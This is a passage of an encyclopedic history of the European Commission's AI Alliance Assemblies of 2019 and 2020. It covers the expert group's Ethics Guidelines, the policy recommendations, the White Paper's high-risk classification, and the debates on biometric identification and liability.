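# The European Commission's AI Alliance Assemblies of 2019 and 2020

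## The forum, the expert group and the Ethics Guidelines, 2018 to April 2019

The European AI Alliance Assemblies of 2019 and 2020 were conferences at which the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, discussed its policy on artificial intelligence with the people and organisations it would affect. The first met in Brussels on 26 June 2019. The second took place online on 9 October 2020 and drew more than 1,400 viewers, according to *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023). Both were gatherings of the European AI Alliance (the AI Alliance), an online forum open to anyone, which the Commission had launched in June 2018. Between the two meetings the Commission moved from voluntary ethics guidelines towards a binding law, so the participants faced rather different questions each time.

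### The strategy of April 2018

The forum came out of a Commission strategy paper of 25 April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) lists the strategy's three pillars as more investment in AI, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. Rugani reads the strategy as an attempt to balance the investment and the framework, promoting the technology for its economic benefits while protecting people from its risks.

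A "legal framework" did not yet mean a new law. On 16 May 2018 Roberto Viola, the director-general in charge of the Commission's digital policy, told the European Parliament's industry committee that his department planned no AI legislation before the Commission's mandate ended in autumn 2019. Petitjean reported this for the Brussels news service Agence Europe in *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*. The strategy did promise to check whether existing law was good enough. When the forum opened a month later, Agence Europe's *Commission launches European artificial intelligence alliance and appoints group of experts* (2018) listed discussion of future regulation among the forum's purposes.

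### How the AI Alliance worked

The AI Alliance runs on Futurium, a discussion site that the Commission built for a forecasting project between 2011 and 2013 and then kept for experiments in public participation. Anyone can read it, but posting requires an EU Login account and a short form. On the 2023 form, which Rugani examined, applicants gave their country, said whether they were joining for themselves or for an organisation, and chose the interest they represented from a dozen options, including industry, trade unions and churches. Approval usually took a few hours. Members could then start forum threads, add documents to a shared library, describe their own practices and, if the editors agreed, write for the blog.

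Membership grew quickly at first. The forum had 2,656 members on 4 February 2019, about 3,000 by June 2019 and over 4,000 by 2021.

According to *The European AI Alliance*, a page on the European Commission's website, the Commission created the forum to steer the work of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group), 52 people whom it appointed in the same month. Before the experts' first workshop, on 20 September 2018, Commission staff put questions to the forum under five headings, among them trusted AI and the uptake of AI by industry. They received 40 replies, a small number for a forum that would have 2,656 members less than five months later. Sioli, the Commission director responsible for AI, explained in a blog post, *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*, that her staff had collected the replies in a single file and presented it to the experts.

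The European Commission's *European AI Alliance Input for the First Workshop of the AI HLEG* contains varied comments. One contributor wanted independent audits of any socially important AI system, with a ban "as a last resort". Another proposed an EU label for trusted applications. Others warned that heavy regulation would keep newcomers out of the market. The most concrete comment came from someone working on software to detect sepsis in premature babies. If the EU required such a system to fully explain each decision, this person wrote, developers might have to give up the more accurate algorithms, and European patients would get worse diagnoses than American ones.

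Some of these ideas came up again in the workshop. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) records a discussion of a seal for trusted AI, and a worry that certification would be hard because most AI is invisible software. It also records that the experts were split over law. Some thought Europe needed no new regulation, and there was concern that rules might come too early. It is impossible to tell whether the forum's file prompted any of this, and labels and audits were fairly obvious proposals in 2018.

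### The 52 experts

The Commission called for candidates in March 2018 and chose the 52 members from nearly 500 applicants. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission and later wrote about it in her own name, says the selectors looked for a balance of gender, age and origin. The members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, chaired the group.

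The balance of interests was more contentious. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, showed slides at the European Parliament that listed 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among the 52. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, pointed out that including the industry's lobbying associations brings the business side to 26, exactly half. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) later counted 56 members, 26 of them from business and only six from civil society. It also found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Two of those it named, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, replied that the money had not affected their work for the group.

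Ursula Pachl, who sat in the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the group was too industry-dominated for its mandate and noted that it had no academic specialist in data protection. But Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, another member and director of the industry association DigitalEurope, called it "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group", according to EUobserver. A Commission spokesperson pointed to the range of disciplines and countries, and explained the shortage of ethicists by saying that the group did not work only on ethics.

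The expert group had to write two documents. The Ethics Guidelines were for people who build and use AI. The second document was a set of policy recommendations to governments and EU institutions, which the group presented at the Brussels assembly.

### The Ethics Guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* appeared on 18 December 2018. It was based on five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair, and operate transparently. The experts took these principles from AI4People, a research project whose framework had Floridi as first author, and derived ten requirements for AI systems from them.

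The draft also had a section on "critical concerns", which covered the identification of people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, autonomous weapons, and long-term possibilities such as artificial consciousness. The experts admitted there that they had not agreed on how serious these concerns were and asked the public for views.

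The consultation ran through the AI Alliance until 1 February 2019, was also open to non-members, and drew 506 replies. According to Rugani, the experts then dropped "do good" as a principle because it could not bind in every case (basic research, for instance, need not aim at any particular good). They also added a requirement on society and the environment, a passage on what to do when principles conflict, and more attention to the workplace. Other replies were less helpful because they contradicted each other. Smuha reports that respondents disagreed about whether the document should discuss artificial general intelligence at all and whether its tone was too negative or too optimistic, and that the experts disagreed on the same points.

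The group published the final text, which is not legally binding, on 8 April 2019. It defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and names four ethical principles. Respect for human autonomy means that people keep control over their own decisions. Prevention of harm covers malicious use as well as accidents. Fairness concerns how benefits and burdens fall on different groups and whether a person can contest a decision. Explicability requires openness about a system's purpose and, as far as possible, an explanation of its decisions to those affected.

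From these principles follow the seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises along these lines:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone is in a position to supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure against attack, with a fallback plan if it fails.
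3. Privacy and data governance: personal data have protection, and the organisation controls the quality of its data and access to them.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and its decisions are traceable.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, on other living beings and on future generations.
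7. Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

The final guidelines reduced the ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging pairs: robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, oversight with autonomy, and accessible design with non-discrimination. Only the sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being, was new.

The last chapter contains the assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for an organisation to put to itself. For example, the principle of autonomy, that AI should not subordinate or manipulate people, corresponds to the requirement of human agency and oversight. Under this requirement, if the system is part of a work process, the organisation is asked whether it has considered how to divide tasks between the system and staff so that people keep proper control. A firm that wanted software to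 allocate shifts would have to decide which allocations a manager must review. This is much more specific than "respect autonomy", but the firm is accountable only to itself, and a bad answer has no legal consequence. The list was provisional, and a public trial of it began at the Brussels assembly.

### "Ethics washing"

Metzinger, one of the expert group's 52 members, attacked the guidelines almost at once in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called them a compromise of which he was "not proud", but in the same sentence also called them the best in the world on the subject. In his slides for the Parliament on 19 March, he had defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

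In extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argues that only people can be trustworthy, and that a bad government with reliable AI would do bad things more effectively. Some experts had made a similar argument at the September workshop, saying that trust would in the end be about organisations. He also found the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". But he called its grounding in European fundamental rights "excellent", as quoted in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), a blog post by a mathematician who had worked with him on passages that the group left out.

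Metzinger was angriest about the loss of the red lines, the uses of AI that Europe should prohibit outright. "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more," he wrote on one of his slides. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had been assigned to draw them up. They held workshops and proposed prohibiting, among other things, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, covert AI and research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger and other members told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Three years later Metzinger told EUobserver, more bluntly, that the industry side had threatened to walk out over the word "non-negotiable" and that the chair had told him to take it out. DigitalEurope's director declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

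The December draft fits this account. It lists all four proposals as "critical concerns", so the 506 respondents were not commenting on proposed bans. Industry was not behind every deletion, though. Klöver and Fanta also report that the section on long-term risks was reduced to a footnote after two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to resign over it.

Defenders of the process answered the charge of stalling. The draft states that the guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and are not meant to deter it. Smuha adds that questions of law belonged in the second document, the policy recommendations, and that the assessment list was meant to keep signing up to voluntary ethics from becoming an "empty PR-exercise".

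That seems a fair description of what the group was asked to do, but the evidence on delay is mixed. Viola had ruled out legislation a month before the expert group existed, so in 2018 there was no bill for the guidelines to delay. But the group's own work on regulation was delayed. Klöver and Fanta report that it stopped in November 2018 because members feared that the guidelines would be late, and it had not resumed when the guidelines came out. The Commission wanted the recommendations by June. They were to be drafted jointly by Pachl, who thought voluntary guidelines far too little, and Bonefeld-Dahl, whose association saw little need for stricter laws.

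## The Brussels assembly of 26 June 2019

The expert group finished its policy recommendations on time and presented them in Brussels on 26 June 2019, at the first assembly of the AI Alliance. More than 500 people took part, according to Connected Automated Driving's *The registration to the second European AI Alliance Assembly are open* (2020), a notice for the following year's event. There seems to be no full official report of the day. The Commission's programme and press announcement survive, but accounts of what the speakers said come mostly from two organisations in the audience. These are the consultancy Aphaia, in its blog post *First European AI Alliance Assembly overview* (2019), and FERMA (2019), a federation of European risk managers.

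### The programme

Anyone could register, though AI Alliance members and organisations that wanted to test the assessment list had priority. In its invitation, *Join the first European AI Alliance Assembly* (2019), the European Commission promised that the workshop discussions would feed into future policy. Some members replied underneath with suggestions for the agenda. Replying for the organisers, Jola Dervishaj told one of them that the agenda was more or less settled and followed the topics members had discussed most during the past year.

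The European Commission's programme lists Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, as opening the day and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the expert group's chair, as presenting the recommendations. Three panels covered the trial of the assessment list, the recommendations, and international governance. The governance panel included officials from the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD. Four parallel workshops of a little over an hour followed, on competitiveness, skills and research, the legal framework (titled "50 shades of (self?)-regulation"), and AI's social and environmental impact. Khalil Rouhana, a deputy director-general at the Commission, closed the day.

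The programme also marks which speakers belonged to the expert group and which came from the wider AI Alliance. On the panels, the experts, the AI Alliance and officials each had five of the 15 places. In the workshops, the experts had ten of the 16 places and the AI Alliance had four, one in each room. So most AI Alliance members could take part only from the audience, and they were responding to a finished text. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* had reported the expert group's final positions on surveillance, weapons and the rating of citizens before the assembly met.

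Accounts differ on the investment target in Gabriel's speech. FERMA reported that she proposed €20 billion a year for 2021 to 2027, using two EU funding programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. In the Commission's own announcement, reposted by AIhub as *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing as new policy recommendations* (2019), the same annual figure applies "over the next decade" and combines public and private investment.

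The Commission's version is very probably right. *An EU Approach to AI* (Ní Cheallacháin, 2019) traces the target to a plan that the Commission drew up with the member states in December 2018, six months before the assembly. The plan aimed at a total of at least €20 billion a year for ten years. The EU's long-term budget runs from 2021 to 2027, which may be why those years appear in FERMA's account. The two programmes could not have supplied the money. According to *Commission-appointed panel publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research* (Science|Business, 2019), Horizon Europe's proposed budget for all fields of research was €94.1 billion. That is about €13 billion a year. Digital Europe had €2.5 billion for AI in total.

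### The trial of the assessment list

From 26 June any organisation could try out the assessment list on its own AI systems and tell the expert group how well it worked. An online survey stayed open until 1 December 2019, the experts interviewed selected companies and public bodies in depth, and members of the AI Alliance could post comments and examples of good practice on the forum. The group planned to present a revised list in early 2020. The Commission announced that more than 300 organisations had expressed interest since April.

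According to Smuha, the experts had wanted to test the list on a few real cases before publishing it, but nine months was too short, so they proposed a public trial to the Commission, which gave them roughly another year. They also doubted that one list would suit everybody. A hospital that buys diagnostic software and a company that recommends songs may both need to think about transparency, but not in the same detail. Aphaia understood that the group planned to produce guidelines for particular sectors as well as a better general list.

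The scope was narrow, however, because FERMA noted that the principles and the seven requirements were not up for review. A company could report that a question was unclear or useless, but not that the group had chosen the wrong requirements. The participants were also volunteers, so their answers were better evidence of whether willing organisations could use the list than of whether it would prevent harm in unwilling ones.

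The trial's effect on legislation was uncertain. FERMA thought the trial would be central to the Commission's approach to regulation. Smuha saw it as a chance for the EU to learn before legislating, but said it was unclear whether the Commission would use the results. Industry liked the trial, and DIGITALEUROPE's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called it "a true landmark for digital policies" in a statement by the organisation (2019). The British technology association techUK argued in *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that the Commission should wait for the results before deciding on any oversight mechanisms.

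### The policy recommendations

The introduction to the AI HLEG's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* divides the 33 recommendations into eight parts. The first four cover the areas where the experts hoped AI would do good: people and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research. The other four cover what this would require: data and infrastructure, skills, governance and regulation, and funding. Many of the recommendations contain several proposals. ALLAI, an organisation founded by members of the group, counts more than a hundred in its summary of the same title.

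Much of the document is about getting more people and firms to use AI. The experts wrote that their Ethics Guidelines were "not enough to ensure that Europe can also materialise the beneficial impact" of the technology. Small and medium-sized firms account for 56% of European turnover, according to the document as cited by Ní Cheallacháin, so Europe would see little of the economic benefit if only large companies adopted AI. The group asked for training, financial support and technical help for smaller firms. VentureBeat reported that the group expected AI sold to businesses to matter more for Europe than the consumer products of the American and Chinese giants. The group also recommended that governments buy trustworthy systems and that the EU draw up a research roadmap, fund more laboratories and let academics split their time between a university and a company.

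The experts saw growth and protection as compatible. Trustworthy AI, they wrote, "should become the only kind of AI in Europe". If that happened, any increase in AI use would be in lawful, ethical and robust AI, and European firms could sell something their competitors lacked. Gabriel made the same commercial argument in the Commission's announcement. The argument depends on customers being willing to pay for trustworthiness, or on a law that keeps all other AI off the market.

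On regulation, the group warned that "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation should be avoided" and preferred broad principles where technology changes quickly. But it also recommended a risk-based approach, in which policymakers would sort AI systems into risk classes and impose stricter duties where the possible harm was greater. According to ALLAI's summary, the experts wanted specifically risky AI to be subject to the precautionary principle, which usually means acting before harm is certain.

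According to Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, the group asked policymakers to consider making a trustworthy AI assessment mandatory for systems that could significantly affect human lives. Smuha mentions three more possible obligations for such systems: keeping their decisions traceable, opening them to audit, and submitting to oversight before use. These proposals went well beyond the Ethics Guidelines. Companies began trying the group's assessment list that same day, but only voluntarily. The group stopped short of recommending a mandatory assessment outright, and it did not settle which systems would qualify.

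The experts wanted the EU to begin by mapping all existing laws relevant to AI and checking whether they still worked. This review could lead to looser rules as well as tighter ones. On data protection, for example, Inside Privacy explains that the experts asked whether the current law was too rigid about researchers' access to public data, and also whether it protected people too little, because its transparency requirements do not cover non-personal data.

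### Scoring and surveillance

The group's firmest recommendation, in ALLAI's wording, was to "ban AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals". It was more careful about surveillance. It warned that a pervasive system built by governments to "secure society" would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", and asked governments to refrain from disproportionate or mass surveillance. It also said people should not be "subject to unjustified personal, physical or mental tracking or identification". Anyone deploying an AI system that interacts with people would have to disclose "that in reality the system is non-human", as quoted in JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019).

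The recommendations covered four subjects from the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had drafted and the group had left out of the Ethics Guidelines two and a half months earlier. The group now called for an outright ban on scoring, and its proposed duty to disclose comes close to a ban on covert AI. Facial identification fell under the limits on "unjustified" tracking, which do not specify who decides what is justified. On weapons, the group recommended only that governments monitor and restrict development. It also asked for a dialogue with stakeholders to define red lines, which it had been unable to finish doing itself.

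Even the proposed ban on scoring left some cases unclear. In a report reposted by Access Now as *EU should ban AI powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance say experts*, The Verge asked whether the ban would extend to insurers, lenders and social media platforms, which all score people in some way. EU lawmakers faced the same question when they later prohibited social scoring. The report's headline also overstated the recommendations, since the experts had asked for limits on surveillance rather than the same kind of ban.

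### Reactions

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, objected to the document's priorities, although its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was one of the 52 experts. *European Union*, Access Now's statement on the recommendations, said their overriding aim was to deploy as much AI as possible, as soon as possible, to the detriment of its trustworthiness. Hidvegi said that Europe needed "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". However, the organisation welcomed the ban on scoring, the call for stronger limits on biometrics and the plan for specific criteria for red lines. It wanted the new Commission to turn these into policy with the help of a more diverse group of people.

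Governments could start spending on training and research at once, while most of the safeguards were things to consider, explore or discuss. If the money came first and the law several years later, the AI that spread in the meantime would be whatever firms chose to build. On this point Access Now seems to have been right about the document, even if the experts meant to promote only trustworthy AI. Homo Digitalis (2019), another digital rights group, which attended the assembly, also acknowledged the experts' work and then asked for concrete action and legislation.

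techUK had the opposite worry. It welcomed the use of public procurement and the review of existing law, but complained that new rules for the "critical concerns" sat badly with the group's warning against prescriptive regulation, and with the voluntary character of the Ethics Guidelines. The inconsistency is real, and the drafting arrangements may explain it, as a consumer advocate and an industry lobbyist were jointly responsible for the part on regulation. techUK's case against the mandatory assessment is less convincing. It argued that companies already cannot legally deploy AI that harms people's human rights. That may be so, but a company that never examines its system may not know that it is breaking the law, and this is what an assessment is for.

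Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, found significant deficits in how the group framed the problems and in whose expertise it represented. He also argued that the group failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure that the information economy depends on. By contrast, techUK had thought the recommendations too negative about cloud computing.

### The debate on regulation

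Participants discussed law in several of the Brussels sessions. On the panel about the trial, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, called for proactive regulation instead of self-regulation, according to Aphaia.

In the legal workshop, Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC wanted the EU to review its existing laws first. "What are the regulatory gaps that we have to address?" she asked. Pachl had already called for more than voluntary guidelines, and the review was part of the recommendations she had helped to draft. It therefore seems unlikely that she was trying to delay new rules, as a speaker from industry might have been.

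Ramak Molavi, a lawyer from the iRights Lab who spoke for the AI Alliance, made the strongest case against relying on self-regulation. She thought it might suit mature companies but not those that wanted to move fast, and that government could not leave the work to industry alone. She believed competition and data protection law already applied to AI, and that the harder problem was putting such rules into practice and testing systems before release. She suggested that obeying the law could become a competitive advantage. She admitted that regulators needed to learn more first, since "everyone wants regulation to be perfect from the beginning".

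Aphaia's account may make the workshop sound more united than it was. Iris Plöger, of the Federation of German Industries, was on the programme, but the blog post includes nothing from her. Aphaia also sells assessments of AI ethics, so it had some commercial interest in regulation.

Raja Chatila, a member of the expert group from the engineering association IEEE, said on the international panel that transparency is more than explainability, and that researchers had not yet solved the scientific problems in either. He argued that engineers could not comply with a law requiring every machine learning system to be explainable "tomorrow". He preferred to set explainability as a long-term goal, because then "people will work on it". Someone on the forum had made a similar point in 2018 about the software for detecting sepsis, but Chatila proposed phasing in the requirement and still thought that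 regulation could steer innovation.

FERMA had the impression that the Commission intended to be cautious, "applying proportionality, flexibility and a sectorial approach". A sector-by-sector approach means, for example, separate decisions about AI in medicine and AI in finance. The words "proportionality" and "flexibility" also appear in Aphaia's quotation from Chatila, who shared a panel with the Commission's Rouhana, so they may have been widely used that day. The caution FERMA described was close to the position of most of these speakers. In Aphaia's account, none of them asked for a single law to cover all AI. They differed from the Commission, as FERMA understood it, mainly in wanting public authorities to take charge sooner.

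FERMA described a leisurely timetable, with the trial followed by a revised list and then another conference around June 2020. This timetable did not last long, as Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days. At a Brussels seminar in October 2019, which Calvi (2019) summarised, Smuha said that the review of existing law would probably now be more limited than the experts had hoped, because there was so little time.

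## The White Paper and the online assembly of 9 October 2020

Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019. Within her first 100 days, on 19 February 2020, the European Commission published a consultation document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (the White Paper), instead of a bill. The White Paper set out options for regulating AI and concluded that a new law "may be needed". When the AI Alliance met again in October, the Commission had the public's replies but had not yet published a proposal.

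### The trial and ALTAI

More than 350 organisations tested the assessment list in the second half of 2019 and sent feedback, which the Commission used to argue for legislation. It wrote in the White Paper that existing law already reflected some of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

The expert group used the same feedback to revise the list. The new version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), was still voluntary and appeared in July 2020 with an online tool that takes an organisation through the questions. Barry O'Sullivan, the group's vice-chair, presented it at the October assembly and recommended it especially to small firms, which can rarely afford to design such checks themselves. In a statement reprinted as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy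 Artificial Intelligence*, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, promised that the experts' work and the public's replies would inform the coming rules.

### The White Paper's test for high-risk AI

The White Paper has two main parts. The "ecosystem of excellence" covers research centres, skills and funding, and the "ecosystem of trust" covers regulation. The Commission argued that people would not take up AI they did not trust, and that companies needed legal certainty. It also feared that member states would take different approaches. Malta had introduced voluntary certification, Denmark had a prototype of a data ethics seal, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban.

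The Commission's own plan was simpler. New mandatory requirements would in principle apply only to high-risk AI, and an application would count as high-risk if it met both of these conditions:

1. An organisation uses it in a sector where the usual activities make significant risks likely. The law would contain a complete list of such sectors, with periodic reviews. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
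2. The organisation also uses it in a way that is likely to create significant risks. Examples are uses that affect a person's legal rights, that could cause injury, death or serious damage, or whose effects people cannot reasonably avoid.

A hospital's appointment system would meet the sector condition but normally not the use condition, because a scheduling error is rarely dangerous enough to justify legislation.

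The White Paper made exceptions for some uses, which would be high-risk in any sector. These were AI for recruitment and in situations affecting workers' rights, and AI for remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies". Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The Commission added that it might treat further applications affecting consumer rights in the same way.

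High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight, with additional rules for remote biometric identification. Providers of other AI could apply for a voluntary quality label, an idea that a contributor to the AI Alliance had also suggested in 2018.

### The consultation

The consultation ran until 14 June 2020 and drew over 1,215 contributions, including 400 position papers, according to the European Commission. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI* reports that 42% of respondents asked for a new regulatory framework, 33% wanted changes to existing legislation, and only 3% thought current law sufficient.

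They were much more divided about scope. While 42.5% agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, 30.6% doubted it. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021) opposed the limit, arguing that a law had to cover more than high-risk uses to protect human rights and counter discrimination. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a news item on the legal site eucrim, reports that 90% of respondents feared AI would lead to violations of fundamental rights. The respondents were volunteers, however, so these shares describe only the people who replied.

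### The assembly

The main source for the assembly is the European Commission's official event report, *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020). It covers two plenary sessions, one for each "ecosystem", and seven workshops, and reports 1,900 online participants from 52 countries. Other accounts give just over 1,400. According to the Commission's web page for the event, also called *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), over 1,400 people followed the sessions live, while 1,900 was the total number of views that day. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of attendance.

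It was public knowledge by then that legislation was coming. Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, mentioned "our upcoming proposal next year" in EU Reporter's announcement *Artificial Intelligence*, published on the day of the assembly. Viewers could take part slightly more than the audience in Brussels had, by voting in polls and sending questions to the speakers.

The plenary on excellence was mostly about talent and money. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University wanted more people with degrees in both AI and another field, such as law or medicine. Christel Fiorina of the French economy ministry complained that different languages and rules made it hard for start-ups to grow across Europe. The speakers agreed that Europe was too afraid of risk. In the workshop on COVID-19, Paul Suetens of KU Leuven described software for analysing chest scans that 65 hospitals had installed.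 Despite the emergency, his team had spent half its time on regulations and approvals. In the workshop on public services, Gianluca Misuraca reported that governments used AI mainly for chatbots, other digital assistants and data analysis, and that AI had changed little so far. The workshop on automation concluded that small firms were slow to benefit from Europe's good research.

### The dispute over "high-risk"

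Roberto Viola opened the plenary on trust. He had ruled out early AI legislation in 2018, but now called regulation necessary because it would guarantee legal certainty. He described a pyramid with risk-free applications at the bottom, those with some risk in the middle and high-risk ones at the top. He admitted that judgements of risk are mostly subjective, but considered damage to people's lives or fundamental rights an objective sign of risk. He said that humans should decide who gets a job or a place at a school.

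Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, had co-chaired the German commission that proposed the five levels. She separated AI that can cause physical harm, such as a drone, from AI that can cause social harm, such as discrimination, manipulation or total surveillance. She thought the criteria by which the law already classifies dangerous devices would still work for physical risks, but that the social risks from AI were new and needed new criteria. Sector was a poor criterion, she argued, because using AI to manage staff, allocate university places or set personalised prices carries the same risks in every sector. She wanted these applications always to count as high-risk, and any application whose risks were unacceptable and not mitigated to be prohibited.

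Several speakers agreed with her about sectors. Andrea Renda found it hard to single any out. He said developers can test for safety risks in a laboratory but cannot anticipate social risks in the same way, so he would begin with clearly risky applications and then continue the discussion with society. Francesca Rossi of IBM said in a later workshop that no sector is high-risk or low-risk in itself. Eirini Zafeiratou of Amazon also preferred to look at how people use and deploy AI. Iban García del Blanco, a member of the European Parliament, came closest to defending the Commission. He said the Parliament's approach was to consider the sector, the specific use and the severity of the possible harm.

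The companies' position is a little surprising. The White Paper classed an application as high-risk only if it met both conditions, so dropping the sector condition could only increase the number of high-risk applications, unless the Commission also narrowed the condition on use. Wendehorst clearly wanted the broader coverage, but it is less clear that Amazon did, since Zafeiratou praised the voluntary guidelines and the assessment list as ways to reduce harm. She may have had a short list of regulated uses in mind.

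One of the polls concerned software that sorts job applications and recommends whom to interview. If a supermarket chain uses it, the software fails the sector condition, because retail was not among the sectors that the Commission named. The same software probably meets both conditions when a hospital uses it to hire nurses, since healthcare was on the list and losing a job opportunity is a significant effect. Yet applicants face the same risk of discrimination in both places. The Commission avoided this inconsistency only through its exception for recruitment, which makes the supermarket's software high-risk as well.

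Wendehorst's approach leads to the same answer more directly, without asking who the employer is. The software can discriminate against applicants but cannot injure them, so the risk is social. She then considers what the software is for, and staff selection is on her list of applications that are always high-risk.

The difference matters more for uses outside the exceptions. If an online shop set a personal price for each customer, Wendehorst would call the system high-risk, but under the White Paper it would not count as high-risk unless the Commission added retail to the list or made another exception. The University of Vienna's account of her speech also gives the example of credit scoring. Finance was not among the named sectors either, although the Commission itself used an automated refusal of a credit card to illustrate human oversight of high-risk AI. Education was also missing,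 although Viola had just mentioned selection for schools. The sectors in the White Paper were only examples, so a final list could have included all of these, but a longer list would have made the sector condition less useful for keeping the law narrow.

Other speakers focused more on how much to regulate than on how to sort the risks. Ursula Pachl, the consumer advocate, called for a much more differentiated approach and pointed to harm from insurance, personalised prices and targeted advertising. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope accepted that facial recognition needed caution, but said that industry already regulated itself well. Mislav Malenica argued that it is hard to regulate what one does not understand, and asked for room to experiment in controlled settings. Renda responded to the general worry about innovation by saying that a well-drafted and well-timed law gives innovation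 direction.

### The two polls

The plenary audience voted on two questions. Most voters said regulation should not be limited to high-risk AI, and most said software for sorting job applications was high-risk. The event report gives no vote counts or percentages, so it does not show how large the majorities were or how many of the 1,400 viewers voted.

The vote on scope contradicted the consultation, where more respondents supported the limit than doubted it. Because there are no numbers for the poll, the consultation is much better evidence of what stakeholders thought. The vote on recruitment software is little evidence on the dispute over sectors, because the White Paper and Wendehorst's approach both classify that software as high-risk. Viola had also just told the audience that humans should make recruitment decisions.

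### Biometric identification

The workshop on biometrics returned to the red lines that the expert group had struggled with in 2019. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, wanted to ban some uses outright. She said that data protection law had not prevented abuse, and listed cases in the EU. An Italian municipality had used the technology to detect loitering, Slovenian authorities had monitored protests, and the EU had funded a project to predict whether migrants were lying, for which she saw no scientific basis. People who know that cameras can identify them may stay away from lawful protests.

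Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, opposed any prohibition. He mentioned useful applications, such as border control and finding terrorists, and wanted testing to verify that systems comply with existing rules, including those against discrimination. Standards bodies were already working on how to measure differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and he thought AI might one day be less biased than people.

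Testing is a reasonable answer to bias, but it does not address Jakubowska's point about protests, because a system that identifies every demonstrator correctly would deter people from protesting at least as much as a faulty one. However, many of Busch's examples would still be allowed under the ban Jakubowska wanted. For example, a gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport confirms one person's identity, which the White Paper had distinguished from searching a crowd.

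The other two panellists took intermediate positions. David Reichel of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights said that one cannot judge whether a system is proportionate without knowing its purpose and who is on the watch list. Javier Rodríguez Saeta, whose company sells facial recognition, supported the White Paper's requirements. The Commission had promised a European debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify remote identification in public places, but had not taken a side.

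### Liability

If an AI system injures someone, the victim may struggle to get compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes producers pay for damage from defective products, but the victim has to prove the defect. Claims against anyone else fall under national law, which often requires proof of fault. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a law professor in Paris, pointed out that fault is especially hard to prove when AI is involved. Panellists also found it unclear whether software counts as a "product", and Aphaia's *Second European AI Alliance Assembly overview* adds that most speakers saw a problem with the directive's ten-year time limit. Outside the workshop, 60.7% of respondents to the consultation favoured revising the directive, according to Wahl.

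Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove fault. The event report's summary of the workshop is short and clear: "The panel supported strict liability for high-risk AI systems." The statements it records are narrower and do not quite agree with each other:

- Corinna Schulze of the software company SAP, who represented DigitalEurope, said that strict liability could apply only in specific high-risk scenarios.
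- Marco Bona, a personal injury lawyer, wanted a new EU regime of strict liability for operators and users of AI, especially for complex products. But he warned against distinguishing between high and low risk.
- Bernhard Koch of the University of Innsbruck preferred to extend the existing directive instead of creating a separate framework. He thought it would be difficult to justify protecting the victim of a self-driving car differently from the victim of an ordinary one.
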